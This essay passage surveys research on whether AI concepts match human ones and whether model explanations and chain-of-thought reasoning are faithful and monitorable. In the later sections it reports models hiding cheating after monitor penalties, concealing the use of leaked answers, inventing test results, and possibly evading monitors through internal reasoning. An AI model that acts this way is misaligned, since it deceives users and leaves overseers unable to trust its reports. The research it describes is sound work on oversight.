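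A proof about a program can't show that the variable "sprinkler on" matches the real sprinkler, just as the drone's proof couldn't show that the value of g was right. But it can show that the variable has only two possible values and that the rest of the program gets no other information about the sprinkler. That would rule out a leak like the one between 0.91 and 0.97, an advantage over an ordinary neural network. The program would still lose anything its named variables couldn't express, as the bird classifier did when it had only 22 concepts.

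## Whether AI systems form the same concepts as people

Developers have to work to keep a variable tied to its label because a model may predict better by using the variable for something else. This would be much easier if the variables that predict best were the ones people already use. A readable world model would then lose little accuracy, and a reporter would only have to translate between concepts that mostly correspond. If the concepts differ, both approaches face an ontology mismatch.

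The natural abstraction hypothesis, which John Wentworth has developed, holds that many kinds of minds will form roughly the same concepts if they learn about the same surroundings. The way babies learn words gives it some everyday support. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. That is too few to rule out many of the word's possible meanings, so babies must do most of the narrowing before they hear the word.

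### Two conditions and a coin

Suppose a box contains two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that lands heads 10% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, tosses it ten times, takes a break and tosses it ten more times. If the first batch is mostly heads, the second probably will be too. The identity of the coin, Λ, is a latent variable that explains the connection between the batches, X₁ and X₂. It meets two conditions:

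- **Mediation.** Once someone knows which coin it is, the first batch reveals nothing more about the second. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Either batch is enough to identify the coin. Whichever result is more common points to the right coin more than 99.8% of the time.

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent variable natural if it meets both conditions. Another of their examples is the temperature of a gas in a closed container. A thermometer gives the same reading in any part of the container. Given the temperature, the exact motion of the molecules in one part reveals almost nothing about the motion of those in a distant part.

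Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about the two batches, but Alice thinks about which coin it is and Bob uses some other latent variable. The theorem assumes only that Bob's variable also meets the mediation condition. Alice can then be sure that her variable can be calculated from Bob's, whichever such variable he uses, if and only if hers is natural.

In one direction, Bob's variable has to account for everything the batches have in common, and both batches reveal the coin, so his variable must reveal it too. In the other direction, Bob might use the full record of the first batch as his variable. That meets the mediation condition, because someone who has the record can learn nothing more from the first batch. Alice's variable must therefore be recoverable from the first batch alone and, by the same argument, from the second alone.

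If each batch is a single toss, the guarantee fails. The two tosses still match 82% of the time, but one toss identifies the coin only 90% of the time. If Bob remembers only that the first toss was heads, Alice can't be sure which coin he is talking about.

The theorem also works when its conditions hold only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell calculate an example with two batches of 1,000 tosses of the same coin, whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone who sees only the second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether heads or tails was more common in the first, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. Most of that uncertainty comes from coins that are nearly fair. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

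### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem guarantees that Bob's variable contains the information Alice needs, but she may find it very hard to extract. The theorem would still apply if Bob stored an encrypted record of the tosses. It also treats two sets of variables as equivalent if each set determines the other. Height and velocity, for example, are equivalent to their sum and difference. The two-number network that predicted the falling ball would therefore count as having the physicist's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which variables.

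A natural latent also depends on which observations people choose. Two cameras pointed at the diamond's pedestal both show the object's appearance, so the natural latent for their images is something like "an object that looks like a diamond". A perfect fake would leave that latent unchanged. To single out the diamond itself, Alice and Bob would need to include an observation that a fake would alter, such as a hardness test, and agree on how to predict its result. But the AI systems people worry about most predict such things better than people can.

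Many sets of observations, such as the single tosses, have no natural latent. When one does exist, the theorem does not show that a mind must use it, but Wentworth and Lorell give an informal reason to expect that many will. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the parts, so a system with limited memory has an incentive to store it and discard the rest. Experiments are needed to show whether trained networks do this.

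### Comparing networks with one another

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that neural networks represent data in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, even if one learned from pictures and another from text. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Pictures and text are both partial records of the same world, like shadows cast by the same objects in Plato's cave.

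To test this, researchers compare which items each model represents as similar. They take about 1,000 pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. If the photograph of a beagle is close to those of a spaniel and a wolf, the beagle's caption should be close to theirs. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of neighbours by chance. The overlap was larger for more capable language models, and so were some scores that compare the whole arrangement of items.

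Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, repeated the comparison with 204 pairs of vision and language models. They found two reasons why some similarity scores are higher for larger networks even when the models have nothing in common. Larger networks use more numbers to represent each item, which produces more accidental similarity. They also have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so there are more chances for a high score by accident.

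To correct for both effects, the team shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and found the best match again. They did this many times and took the score c that only about 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceeded. Then

calibrated score = (observed score − c) / (1 − c)

or zero if the observed score is below c. Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.20 with c at 0.05, and a large pair scores 0.40 with c at 0.30. The raw score has doubled, but the calibrated scores are 0.16 and 0.14, so there is no sign of convergence.

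After this correction, the correlation between language ability and a common measure of the whole arrangement fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly matched in which items were neighbours, but not in how far apart they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge only on local relationships.

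You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, argue that the convergence is not limited to local relationships. They connected all the items in each model into a single tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models' trees shared. This agreement also survived the correction and generally grew with the models' ability, but it weakened when they required linked items to be about the same distance apart in both models. On this account, networks converge across the whole collection on which things are related, but much less on how closely. However, the tree is only partly a test of global structure, because the shortest tree always links every item to its nearest neighbour, which makes at least half of its links local.

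The agreement between pictures and text may also be coarse. A collection of 1,000 pictures might include only a few dogs, so two models can agree on a beagle's nearest neighbour just by grouping dogs together. In a much larger collection, they would have to pick the same dog out of thousands. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that as the collection grew, agreement on the single nearest neighbour fell 50-fold between vision and language models, but at most twofold between models of the same kind of data. The evidence for convergence is weakest for fine distinctions, and an auditor needs those to know whether a model distinguishes a diamond from a good fake.

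These experiments compare models only with other models. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to people. If human brains share the representation that models are converging on, more capable models should also match human brain activity more closely. But according to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), no similarity score settles what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. A variable that responds to both diamonds and perfect fakes might mean "diamond" and be wrong about the fakes, or it might mean "diamond or perfect fake" and be right about both. If the pictures used to compare two models included no fakes, the models could have identical neighbours for every picture and still differ in whether such a variable means "diamond" or "diamond or perfect fake".

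### When training recovers the true variables

Researchers don't agree on what the networks are converging to, as *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) acknowledges. Many assume that it is the hidden causes of the data. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) points out that most methods for comparing representations or extracting concepts assume that learning reverses the process that generated the data. Data alone can't guarantee this, because other variables may fit the data just as well. But Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) proved in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* that a network can recover the true variables if it learns many tasks and prefers simple solutions.

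A hallway light has a switch at each end and is on when the switches are in the same position. If s and t are the switch positions, with +1 for up and −1 for down, the product s × t is +1 when the light is on and −1 when it is off. A network could represent the hallway by the two switches or by the first switch and the light, since each pair determines the other.

Zhang and colleagues measure complexity by degree, the largest number of variables that a formula multiplies together. For a network that represents the two switches, a question about the second switch has degree 1 and a question about the light has degree 2. For a network that represents the first switch and the light, a question about the light has degree 1 and a question about the second switch has degree 2, because t = s × light. A network biased toward low degree will therefore represent the switches if most of its tasks concern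 them, and the light if most concern the light.

If there is only one task, the network gains nothing by representing hidden variables at all, since a direct solution is never more complex. With many tasks, it can learn a representation once and reuse it. If there are d hidden yes-or-no variables, the shared representation is simpler overall once

total degree saved across all tasks > d²

With 10 hidden variables and a saving of 2 per task, 51 tasks are enough. The main result is that a network that prefers simple functions recovers the true variables if the tasks also tend to be simple in terms of those variables. Recovery also depends on the network's design, because a function that is simple for one type of network may be complicated for another.

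The conditions are partly encouraging for language models, which learn a huge number of tasks, most of them based on text that people wrote for each other, so the concepts that make those tasks simple are likely to be human ones. A system that learns to operate the vault's machinery has different tasks, and nonhuman concepts may make those simpler. Even a network that recovers the true causes may not share our concepts. For example, it could represent the influenza virus perfectly while the people questioning it still believe that miasma, or bad air, causes the disease.

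### Kepler's concepts and Newton's

Vafa and colleagues' orbit experiment is often cited as evidence against convergence, because their network predicted planets' positions without learning Newton's law. The network had 109 million parameters and was trained on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

To test what the network had learned, the team trained a separate copy of it on each of 100 small datasets, each based on a different simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. If the network represented orbits in those terms, it should have made similar predictions for orbits with similar masses, positions and velocities. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different orbits and different predictions for similar ones.

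The team trained the network to predict forces in 10,000 solar systems, then had a program search for formulas that matched its predictions. This search produced the nonsensical laws of gravity. In one of the five samples, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, not on distance. When a comparison model received the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found Newton's law every time.

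Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves in the board game Othello, and about 90% of the networks' top predictions were legal. When the team then trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. As the hallway example would lead us to expect, the network had grouped together boards that people would consider different, because the difference didn't matter for its task.

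Liu and colleagues blamed the way the network encoded coordinates, which gave it a poor map of space. The best linear estimate of a planet's position from the network's learned codes for each coordinate had an R² of only 0.86, and a network needs accurate distances to calculate gravity. After they fixed this problem, the network's concepts depended on how many past positions it was given. The table gives the R² of the best linear estimates from its internal activity.

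| Past positions available | Gravitational force | Shape of the elliptical orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

These estimates show that the activity of the network given two positions contains information about the forces, but not that the network would use this information in a new task, as the original test required. The design also nearly guarantees the result, because a network that sees only two positions can hardly predict the third without working out how gravity bends the path.

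This evidence is more favourable to convergence than the original experiment, since Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces are both human concepts. It also shows that two good models of the same data can use different concepts. The network that saw 100 positions predicted better because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. The ellipse also comes closer to being a natural latent for distant stretches of the orbit, because any stretch is enough to estimate it, whereas the force changes all the time. If that is right, natural concepts suit a particular kind of prediction and may not explain why the planet moves as it does. An auditor who wanted to know what would happen if the sun lost half its mass would need Newton's forces.

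### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The chess program AlphaZero is a good test of whether AI systems form the same concepts as people, because it learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could still accurately estimate many human chess concepts from the program's internal activity. This is some of the best evidence that machines and people converge on similar concepts, although in chess both have the same fixed rules and single aim. Even if an AI system has concepts that people lack, people may be able to learn them.

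Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for the concepts that people don't have. Their method works like this:

1. They found positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Concepts that matter there are likely to be ones the program learned late.
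2. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with weaker lines it had considered. They searched for a direction in its internal activity that scored the chosen line at least as high as the weaker ones at every step, using as few of the network's numbers as possible. Each such direction was a candidate concept.
3. They collected other positions in which the same direction separated good lines from weak ones, and used them to train an early version of AlphaZero that rarely found the right move. They kept a concept only if this student then did better on new examples. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
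4. They checked whether they could reconstruct the direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human games. If not, they rejected it as too familiar, which removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidates survived. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the surviving concepts, with each working on three or four. They attempted a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted a new set. Each stage had about four puzzles per concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

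| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they improved from 25% to 47%. In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. Because of that weakness, AlphaZero could sacrifice its queen several moves later for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would have lost. Each step was familiar to chess players, but the combination went against their usual principles.

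Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept was statistically significant by the paper's calculation, but the sample is tiny. If teaching had no effect, and scores that changed were equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight of the ten changed scores would be rises about 5% of the time. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier, or the grandmasters may have learned to look for strange moves in general without learning the particular concepts. The researchers tested for something similar with the AI students by training some on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but no grandmaster practised on random positions for comparison. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept.

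At most, the study shows that people can learn some unfamiliar concepts. The researchers chose concepts that another network could learn from a few examples, and looked only for those that correspond to a single direction in AlphaZero's activity. The rejected candidates don't show that people can't learn most of what AlphaZero knows either, since many may have been noise or applied to only one position. Nobody knows what share of AlphaZero's advantage over people the 13 concepts explain.

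The grandmasters also learned without being told which concept each puzzle illustrated, and the researchers warn that their descriptions may not fully capture the concepts. Learning this way may improve someone's chess, but an auditor has to say what a variable stands for and notice when it is wrong. Few fields have teachers as reliable as AlphaZero or students as skilled as world champions.

### The observation that would decide

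A model could group dogs with dogs whether or not its concepts match people's, so a test needs cases where the usual signs of a concept are misleading. Researchers could train several capable chemistry models with different designs and data, withholding all mention of some substances that chemists believed were safe until laboratory tests showed otherwise. In each model, they would find the variable that best matches "toxic" for substances whose effects nobody disputes, then check whether it also matches for the withheld ones. They should count only substances whose effects on living cells the model predicts correctly, because otherwise a wrong answer might reflect ignorance instead of a different concept.

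If models converge on human concepts, the variables from different models should match each other and laboratory results, and match more closely as the models become more capable. If the models' concepts only partly overlap with human ones, the variables will match for familiar poisons but not for surprising ones, even in models that correctly predict which cells will die.

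## Whether a model's own account of its reasoning can be trusted

Researchers could also ask a model what it means by "toxic". Language models readily explain their answers, and many write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Anyone can read these explanations, but they may not describe what the model computed.

A model generates each word based on the text before it, so reasoning written before an answer can influence that answer. An explanation written afterwards can only describe how the model reached the answer, and that description may be inaccurate.

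### How Claude adds 36 and 59

After adding 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1. Anthropic's researchers found that it had instead estimated that the sum was near 92 and got the last digit from something like a memorised table, in which a 6 and a 9 give a 5. Together these gave 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Like the human simulator in the vault example, Claude gave the account a person would expect.

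Claude's method and the schoolbook method produce different mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85, whereas combining a rough estimate of 102 with a last digit of 5 gives 105.

If Claude had written out the schoolbook steps before answering, the same explanation might have been true, since it could have read the carried 1 in its own text and used it. But steps written before the answer can also mislead. In another experiment, Claude had to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. Claude can't compute that cosine directly. It wrote that the value was 0.8, which it had got by dividing the user's 4 by 5. (The true value is about 0.76.) When the researchers changed the user's answer, Claude's reasoning changed to match. On an easier problem that required the square root of 0.64, Claude did compute the root, and a wrong suggestion from the user didn't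 change its answer.

### Planting a hint

Tracing a single answer through a network takes a lot of work, so most researchers use tests that need only the model's text. In the most common one, they plant a hint and see whether the model admits to using it. The version in Zaman and Srivastava works like this:

1. The model reasons in writing about a multiple-choice question and picks an answer.
2. The experimenters choose one of the other options at random and add a line saying that a Stanford professor favours it.
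3. The model answers again. The experimenters keep only the cases in which it switches to the professor's option. The model always chooses its most likely next word, so the switch can't be due to chance.
4. A second language model reads the new reasoning and judges whether it mentions the hint.

In 2025, Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they rely on. The models did so less than 20% of the time, according to Jia and Mu (2026) in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. This result and similar findings from 2023 became a standard argument against trusting models' written reasoning.

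In newer results, models disclose what influenced them much more often in their reasoning text than in their answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long "thinking" text and then a separate answer for the user. The models acknowledged the hint only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%, which leaves 32.3% in which they acknowledged it in both. A reader of the thinking text would therefore have learned of the hint in about 88% of cases, and a reader of the answer alone in about 33%.

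The studies used different models and hints, and judges can be strict or lenient about what counts as a mention, so the results don't show that models became four times as open in a year. Zaman and Srivastava tested a reasoning model, Qwen-3-32B, and a large conventional one, and found that the hint was missing from the reasoning in at least 65% of cases. Only 36% of the mentions their judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. There were about 116 real mentions for every 100 it reported, so its total was roughly right, but its verdicts on individual pieces of reasoning were unreliable.

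Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a less artificial test. The company gave the model programming tasks whose solutions had leaked into the files, for example because the files included a newer version of the software with the fault already fixed. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Three other recent Claude models, including Claude Opus 5, did so more often. The test covers only the final message, so the model may have been more open in its thinking text, but most users would still want to be told that it had copied the fix instead of writing it.

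### Whether an omission is a falsehood

Zaman and Srivastava's view is that reasoning that doesn't mention the hint may only be incomplete. To support this, they ran other tests on the cases that had failed the hint test.

In one test, researchers replaced all of a model's written reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning must have contributed to it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their experiments, and in up to 72% for the larger models with one kind of hint. In another test, researchers altered the model's weights to erase the information in a single reasoning step, then asked for an answer without any written reasoning. For the smallest Llama model, at least half of the cases had a step whose erasure changed the answer. The two tests often gave conflicting results. A Gemma model did better on the first and worse on the second, while the smallest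 Llama did well on both. Sun also concludes that no single measure of an explanation is good enough for every task.

They also sampled 128 responses to each question, to see whether a model that omitted the hint in one response would mention it in another. With the professor's hint, the Gemma model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the hint shapes the reasoning every time, though the model only sometimes mentions it. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13% of responses would reach almost the same figure, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 89%. An auditor usually reads one response, and with such a model would learn of the hint only 13% of the time.

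For the small models, extra attempts made little difference with two other hints, one in the question's metadata and one that marked an option with black squares. Zaman and Srivastava argue that if mentions were a matter of luck, extra attempts would make them more common with every kind of hint. But the increase would be small if the models hardly ever mention these hints. If the chance of a mention is 1 in 1,000 per attempt, the chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts is only about 1.6%.

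Their best evidence comes from measuring separately how much a hint affects the answer directly and how much it does so through the written reasoning. Suppose a model gives option C a probability of 10% without a hint. If the experimenters add the hint but keep the reasoning the model wrote without it, and the probability rises to 30%, the hint has a direct effect of 20 percentage points. If they instead leave out the hint but supply the reasoning the model wrote with it, and the probability rises to 35%, the hint has an indirect effect of 25 points. With the professor's hint, the measured indirect effects were clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning didn't mention the professor. The metadata hint affected answers mostly directly, while the black squares affected them mostly through the reasoning.

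So the reasoning often influenced the answer, but that doesn't make it trustworthy. In the cosine problem, the user's hint affected the answer through the figure of 0.8, but the reasoning didn't mention the hint. A reader would have taken the reasoning for an independent check of the user's result. An argument that moves the model towards a professor's answer may well persuade the reader too.

The hint test is still more useful to an auditor, because it checks whether the text reveals an influence the auditor doesn't already know about. Zaman and Srivastava accept the test as a measure of what models report. They also warn developers against training models to mention planted hints, because a model could learn to do that without disclosing anything else more often.

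*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a finding by Mirtaheri and Belkin that a model's internal activity, before it writes any reasoning, can reveal whether it will use the hint. A simple detector applied to this activity predicted hint use as accurately as a language model that read all of the reasoning.

### Changing a step

Jia and Mu tested whether a model relies on the particular steps it writes. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, changed one step, and deleted everything after it. In a school maths problem, for example, they might change a 2 to a 7. The model then continued from the altered text. If it still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined the result.

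The main experiment used Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model, and 21,238 altered pieces of reasoning.

| Task | Usual accuracy | Followed the altered step to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning problems | 57.9% | 40.9% |

When the model didn't follow the altered step, it either corrected the error openly or silently ignored it. Jia and Mu couldn't measure this distinction well, because the share of these cases judged to be silent ranged from 4% to 89% depending on the judge's instructions. However, two people who labelled 500 cases agreed every time on whether the model had followed the error.

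The kind of error might also explain the difference in the table, because Jia and Mu changed numbers and operations in the maths problems but inserted false statements elsewhere. They therefore tested the missing combinations. The model followed false statements in school maths only 6.5% of the time, but followed changed numbers in a harder set of arithmetic problems 64.5% of the time. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. A Llama model showed the same pattern. A DeepSeek model trained to reason at length followed altered steps less often on all kinds of task.

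Jia and Mu conclude that monitoring a model's written reasoning has problems at both ends of task difficulty. On easy tasks, the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, so the text reveals nothing about how the model reached it. On hard tasks, errors in the reasoning affect the answer before a monitor can step in. The second problem seems less serious, because if a person can review the reasoning before anyone acts on the answer, they can check the steps that determined it.

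As Jia and Mu acknowledge, the test shows whether the text influences the answer, but not whether the text describes the computation that produced it. If someone changed 0.8 to 0.6 in the cosine problem, Claude's answer would probably change from 4 to 3. The reasoning would then pass the test, even though it doesn't show where the 0.8 came from.

### Predicting the next answer

Hint tests become less informative as models improve, because better models use the hint less often, which leaves no influence for their explanations to disclose. For this reason, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a model's explanations help an observer predict its other answers.

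Suppose a model decides that a patient doesn't have heart disease and explains that the patient's age was decisive. The observer then sees a second patient who is older but otherwise the same, and has to predict the model's verdict. If age really was decisive, the explanation should help. Mayne and colleagues used five language models as observers. Each made one prediction without the explanation and one with it. The score is

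(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanations raise the observers' accuracy from 70% to 80%, they eliminate a third of the mistakes, so the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 33%.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and models from the Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, on 7,000 pairs of cases. Most came from real records about health, employment and income, and the two records in each pair differed in at most two details. Every model's explanations helped on average, with scores from 11% to 37%. The average score was 43% for predicting diabetes but only 6% for moral dilemmas. No explanation could have made prediction perfect, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Because of this inconsistency, Qwen3-32B could have scored at most 78%, and it scored 36%.

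Explanations could score well simply because they contain sensible remarks about heart disease. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer but had no access to the first model's workings.

| Models explained | Score with their own explanations | Score with another model's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
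| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that models' own explanations did better than outsiders' in every model family, which suggests that models know something about themselves that an outsider doesn't. But the difference was small: about nine-tenths of the benefit remained when the explanation came from another model that could only guess. A capable outsider would therefore have told the observers most of what they learned, much as any model could explain Claude's addition by describing how children learn to carry.

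The averages also include some bad failures. For 5% to 15% of explanations, all five observers predicted wrongly. The rate was about 6% to 9% for the leading companies' models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that an average score may not be enough where safety is critical. Their models had no obvious reason to mislead anyone, but a model that did could hide a rare behaviour and still score well by explaining all its ordinary decisions accurately.

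### When a model has to write things down

An AI system with an opaque world model may still have to reason in readable steps. Language models partly work this way because they produce each word by passing information through a fixed number of layers, 94 in Qwen3-235B. If a problem needs more consecutive steps than the layers can perform, the model has to write an intermediate result into its text and start again from the first layer. People can read that result if the words have their usual meaning.

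In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) asked 13 leading models to answer questions without readable reasoning steps, either straight after the question or after a string of irrelevant text, such as a list of animals. The string was the same for every question, so it couldn't contain information about the answer, but it still raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points on tasks such as multiplying four-digit numbers. Irrelevant text gives a model more positions at which to compute in parallel, but doesn't allow more consecutive steps.

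Extra computation may not explain all of the gain. In one experiment with Qwen3-235B, the improvement remained even when the researchers prevented the model from using the question while it processed the irrelevant text. The irrelevant text also helped less than ordinary written reasoning. A larger Qwen model solved almost none of the problems with five to seven nested arithmetic operations without reasoning, and adding irrelevant text didn't help.

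This supports an argument that Baherwani and colleagues attribute to Korbak and colleagues, that models often have to write out their reasoning on complex problems even if they can skip it on simple ones. It also fits the pattern in Jia and Mu's results. A plan to escape human oversight would probably be complicated, so some of it might have to appear in the text. But this safeguard lasts only while such plans are too hard for a model to work out without writing them down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without written steps, which suggests that problems have to be increasingly hard before a model needs to write out its reasoning.

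### Reasoning in unnamed internal states

Developers can also let a model reason without words. Baherwani and colleagues describe a method by Hao and colleagues in which the model uses its last internal state as its next input, instead of choosing a word. It can then carry out a long series of steps that nobody can read.

If a model chooses from 131,072 possible pieces of text, each choice conveys at most 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each can hold up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much. A model may not use all of this capacity, but it no longer has to express an intermediate result as a piece of text.

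Other methods lie in between. One gradually removes the written steps during training until the model answers without them, and a model trained this way solved more than half of a standard set of school maths problems. Another mixes readable text with symbols that have no assigned meaning. In 2026 Ramji and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach a language model to reason in an abstract language that people can't interpret. Baherwani and colleagues expect developers to pursue such methods because shorter outputs cost less to produce and because rivals can't train their own models on reasoning that never appears in the text.

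A model that reasons in internal states instead of text can still explain itself afterwards, and researchers could plant hints or test whether its explanations help observers. But they could no longer change a written step to see whether the answer depends on it, or search the written reasoning for a dangerous plan. They would have to translate the internal states, which brings back the difficulty of training an honest reporter.

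### What training does to the text

Even if a model keeps reasoning in words, training can make those words less informative. The risk is clearest when trainers reward a model for the content of its reasoning. If they penalise it for writing that it intends to cheat, it may learn to cheat without writing down its intention. Baherwani and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues in which models learned to hide their cheating after being penalised by a monitor that read their reasoning.

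OpenAI says it avoids penalising misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. In May 2026, however, OpenAI disclosed in *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* that it had accidentally done a limited amount of such grading, which affected released models. The company corrected the reward systems and found "no clear evidence" that the reasoning had become harder to monitor. That is somewhat reassuring, but weaker than evidence that no harm occurred.

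Reasoning can also become harder to read even when no one grades it. Rewarding correct answers does not in itself encourage reasoning that outsiders can follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 describes the model's reasoning as somewhat denser than that of earlier models, with more jargon and difficult language.

Developers also measure whether models can control what they write in their reasoning. In a typical test, a model must solve a difficult problem without using a certain word in its reasoning. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treats failure as reassuring, because a model that can't keep a word out of its reasoning would presumably struggle to keep a plan out. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 followed such instructions more often than any earlier Claude model except Mythos Preview. The company calls this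 weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Omitting a word when instructed is much easier than concealing a plan that the model needs to think through.

For now, both companies monitor what their models write. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports that monitors with access to the reasoning do far better than those given only a model's actions and final outputs, and that longer reasoning is easier to monitor. It describes most leading reasoning models as "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". Its comparison included models from other developers that are now old, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2 Thinking, so this assessment may not hold for current systems.

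Anthropic also compares what Claude writes with its internal activity, using the tool that translates this activity into English. In one session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a game and stated that the second had won decisively "in my runs". The tool's descriptions indicated that the model was making the runs up, which could be confirmed without the tool because the model had no means of running code. In some other transcripts, the model debated at length whether to take a harmful action, while the tool's descriptions suggested that it had decided to act before the debate began. The text alone can't show whether this is true, so the finding depends on the tool's accuracy.

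## Whether an explanation drawn from a model's internals can be trusted

When a model doesn't describe its own reasoning accurately, researchers can examine the computation directly. They can record every number in a neural network, rerun the network as often as they like and change any part of it. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the one exact explanation every network has, a full trace of its calculation, is neither concise nor illuminating. A useful explanation has to leave out most of the trace, so researchers need to check that they left out the right things.

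### Swapping one part of a computation

Researchers often start with a guess about how a network does something simple. Suppose they think that a language model adds two-digit numbers by working out whether the last digits add up to 10 or more and, if so, carrying a 1. They can test the guess like this:

1. They give the model 38 + 45. The last digits make 13, so there is a 1 to carry, and the model answers 83.
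2. They give it 21 + 16, where there is nothing to carry, and record the activity of the part that they think represents the carry.
3. They run 38 + 45 again, but replace that part's activity with the recording.
4. If they are right about the part, the model should now leave out the carried 1 and answer 73.

They repeat this with many pairs of sums to get a swap score (formally, interchange intervention accuracy). A score of 100% means that every answer changed as predicted.

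Researchers can also remove a part, often by fixing its activity at an average value. Removal tests whether the model needs the part, while a swap tests whether the part can control the answer. But networks often have more than one way to compute the same answer. If another part takes over after the removal, the part that normally produces the answer will look unimportant.

Other researchers start with the network instead of a guess about how it works. They look for a circuit, a small set of connections that can produce the behaviour on its own, and then try to work out what each part of it does. OpenAI's team did this with its weight-sparse transformers.

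### How much the features leave out

In an ordinary language model, one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for patterns across many neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a long list of such patterns, called features, and describes the activity in a layer as

activity = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + remainder

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each a is the strength of one feature. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one piece of text, so people have relatively few features to examine. They name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic's researchers used a related method to find the Texas features that they replaced with California ones.

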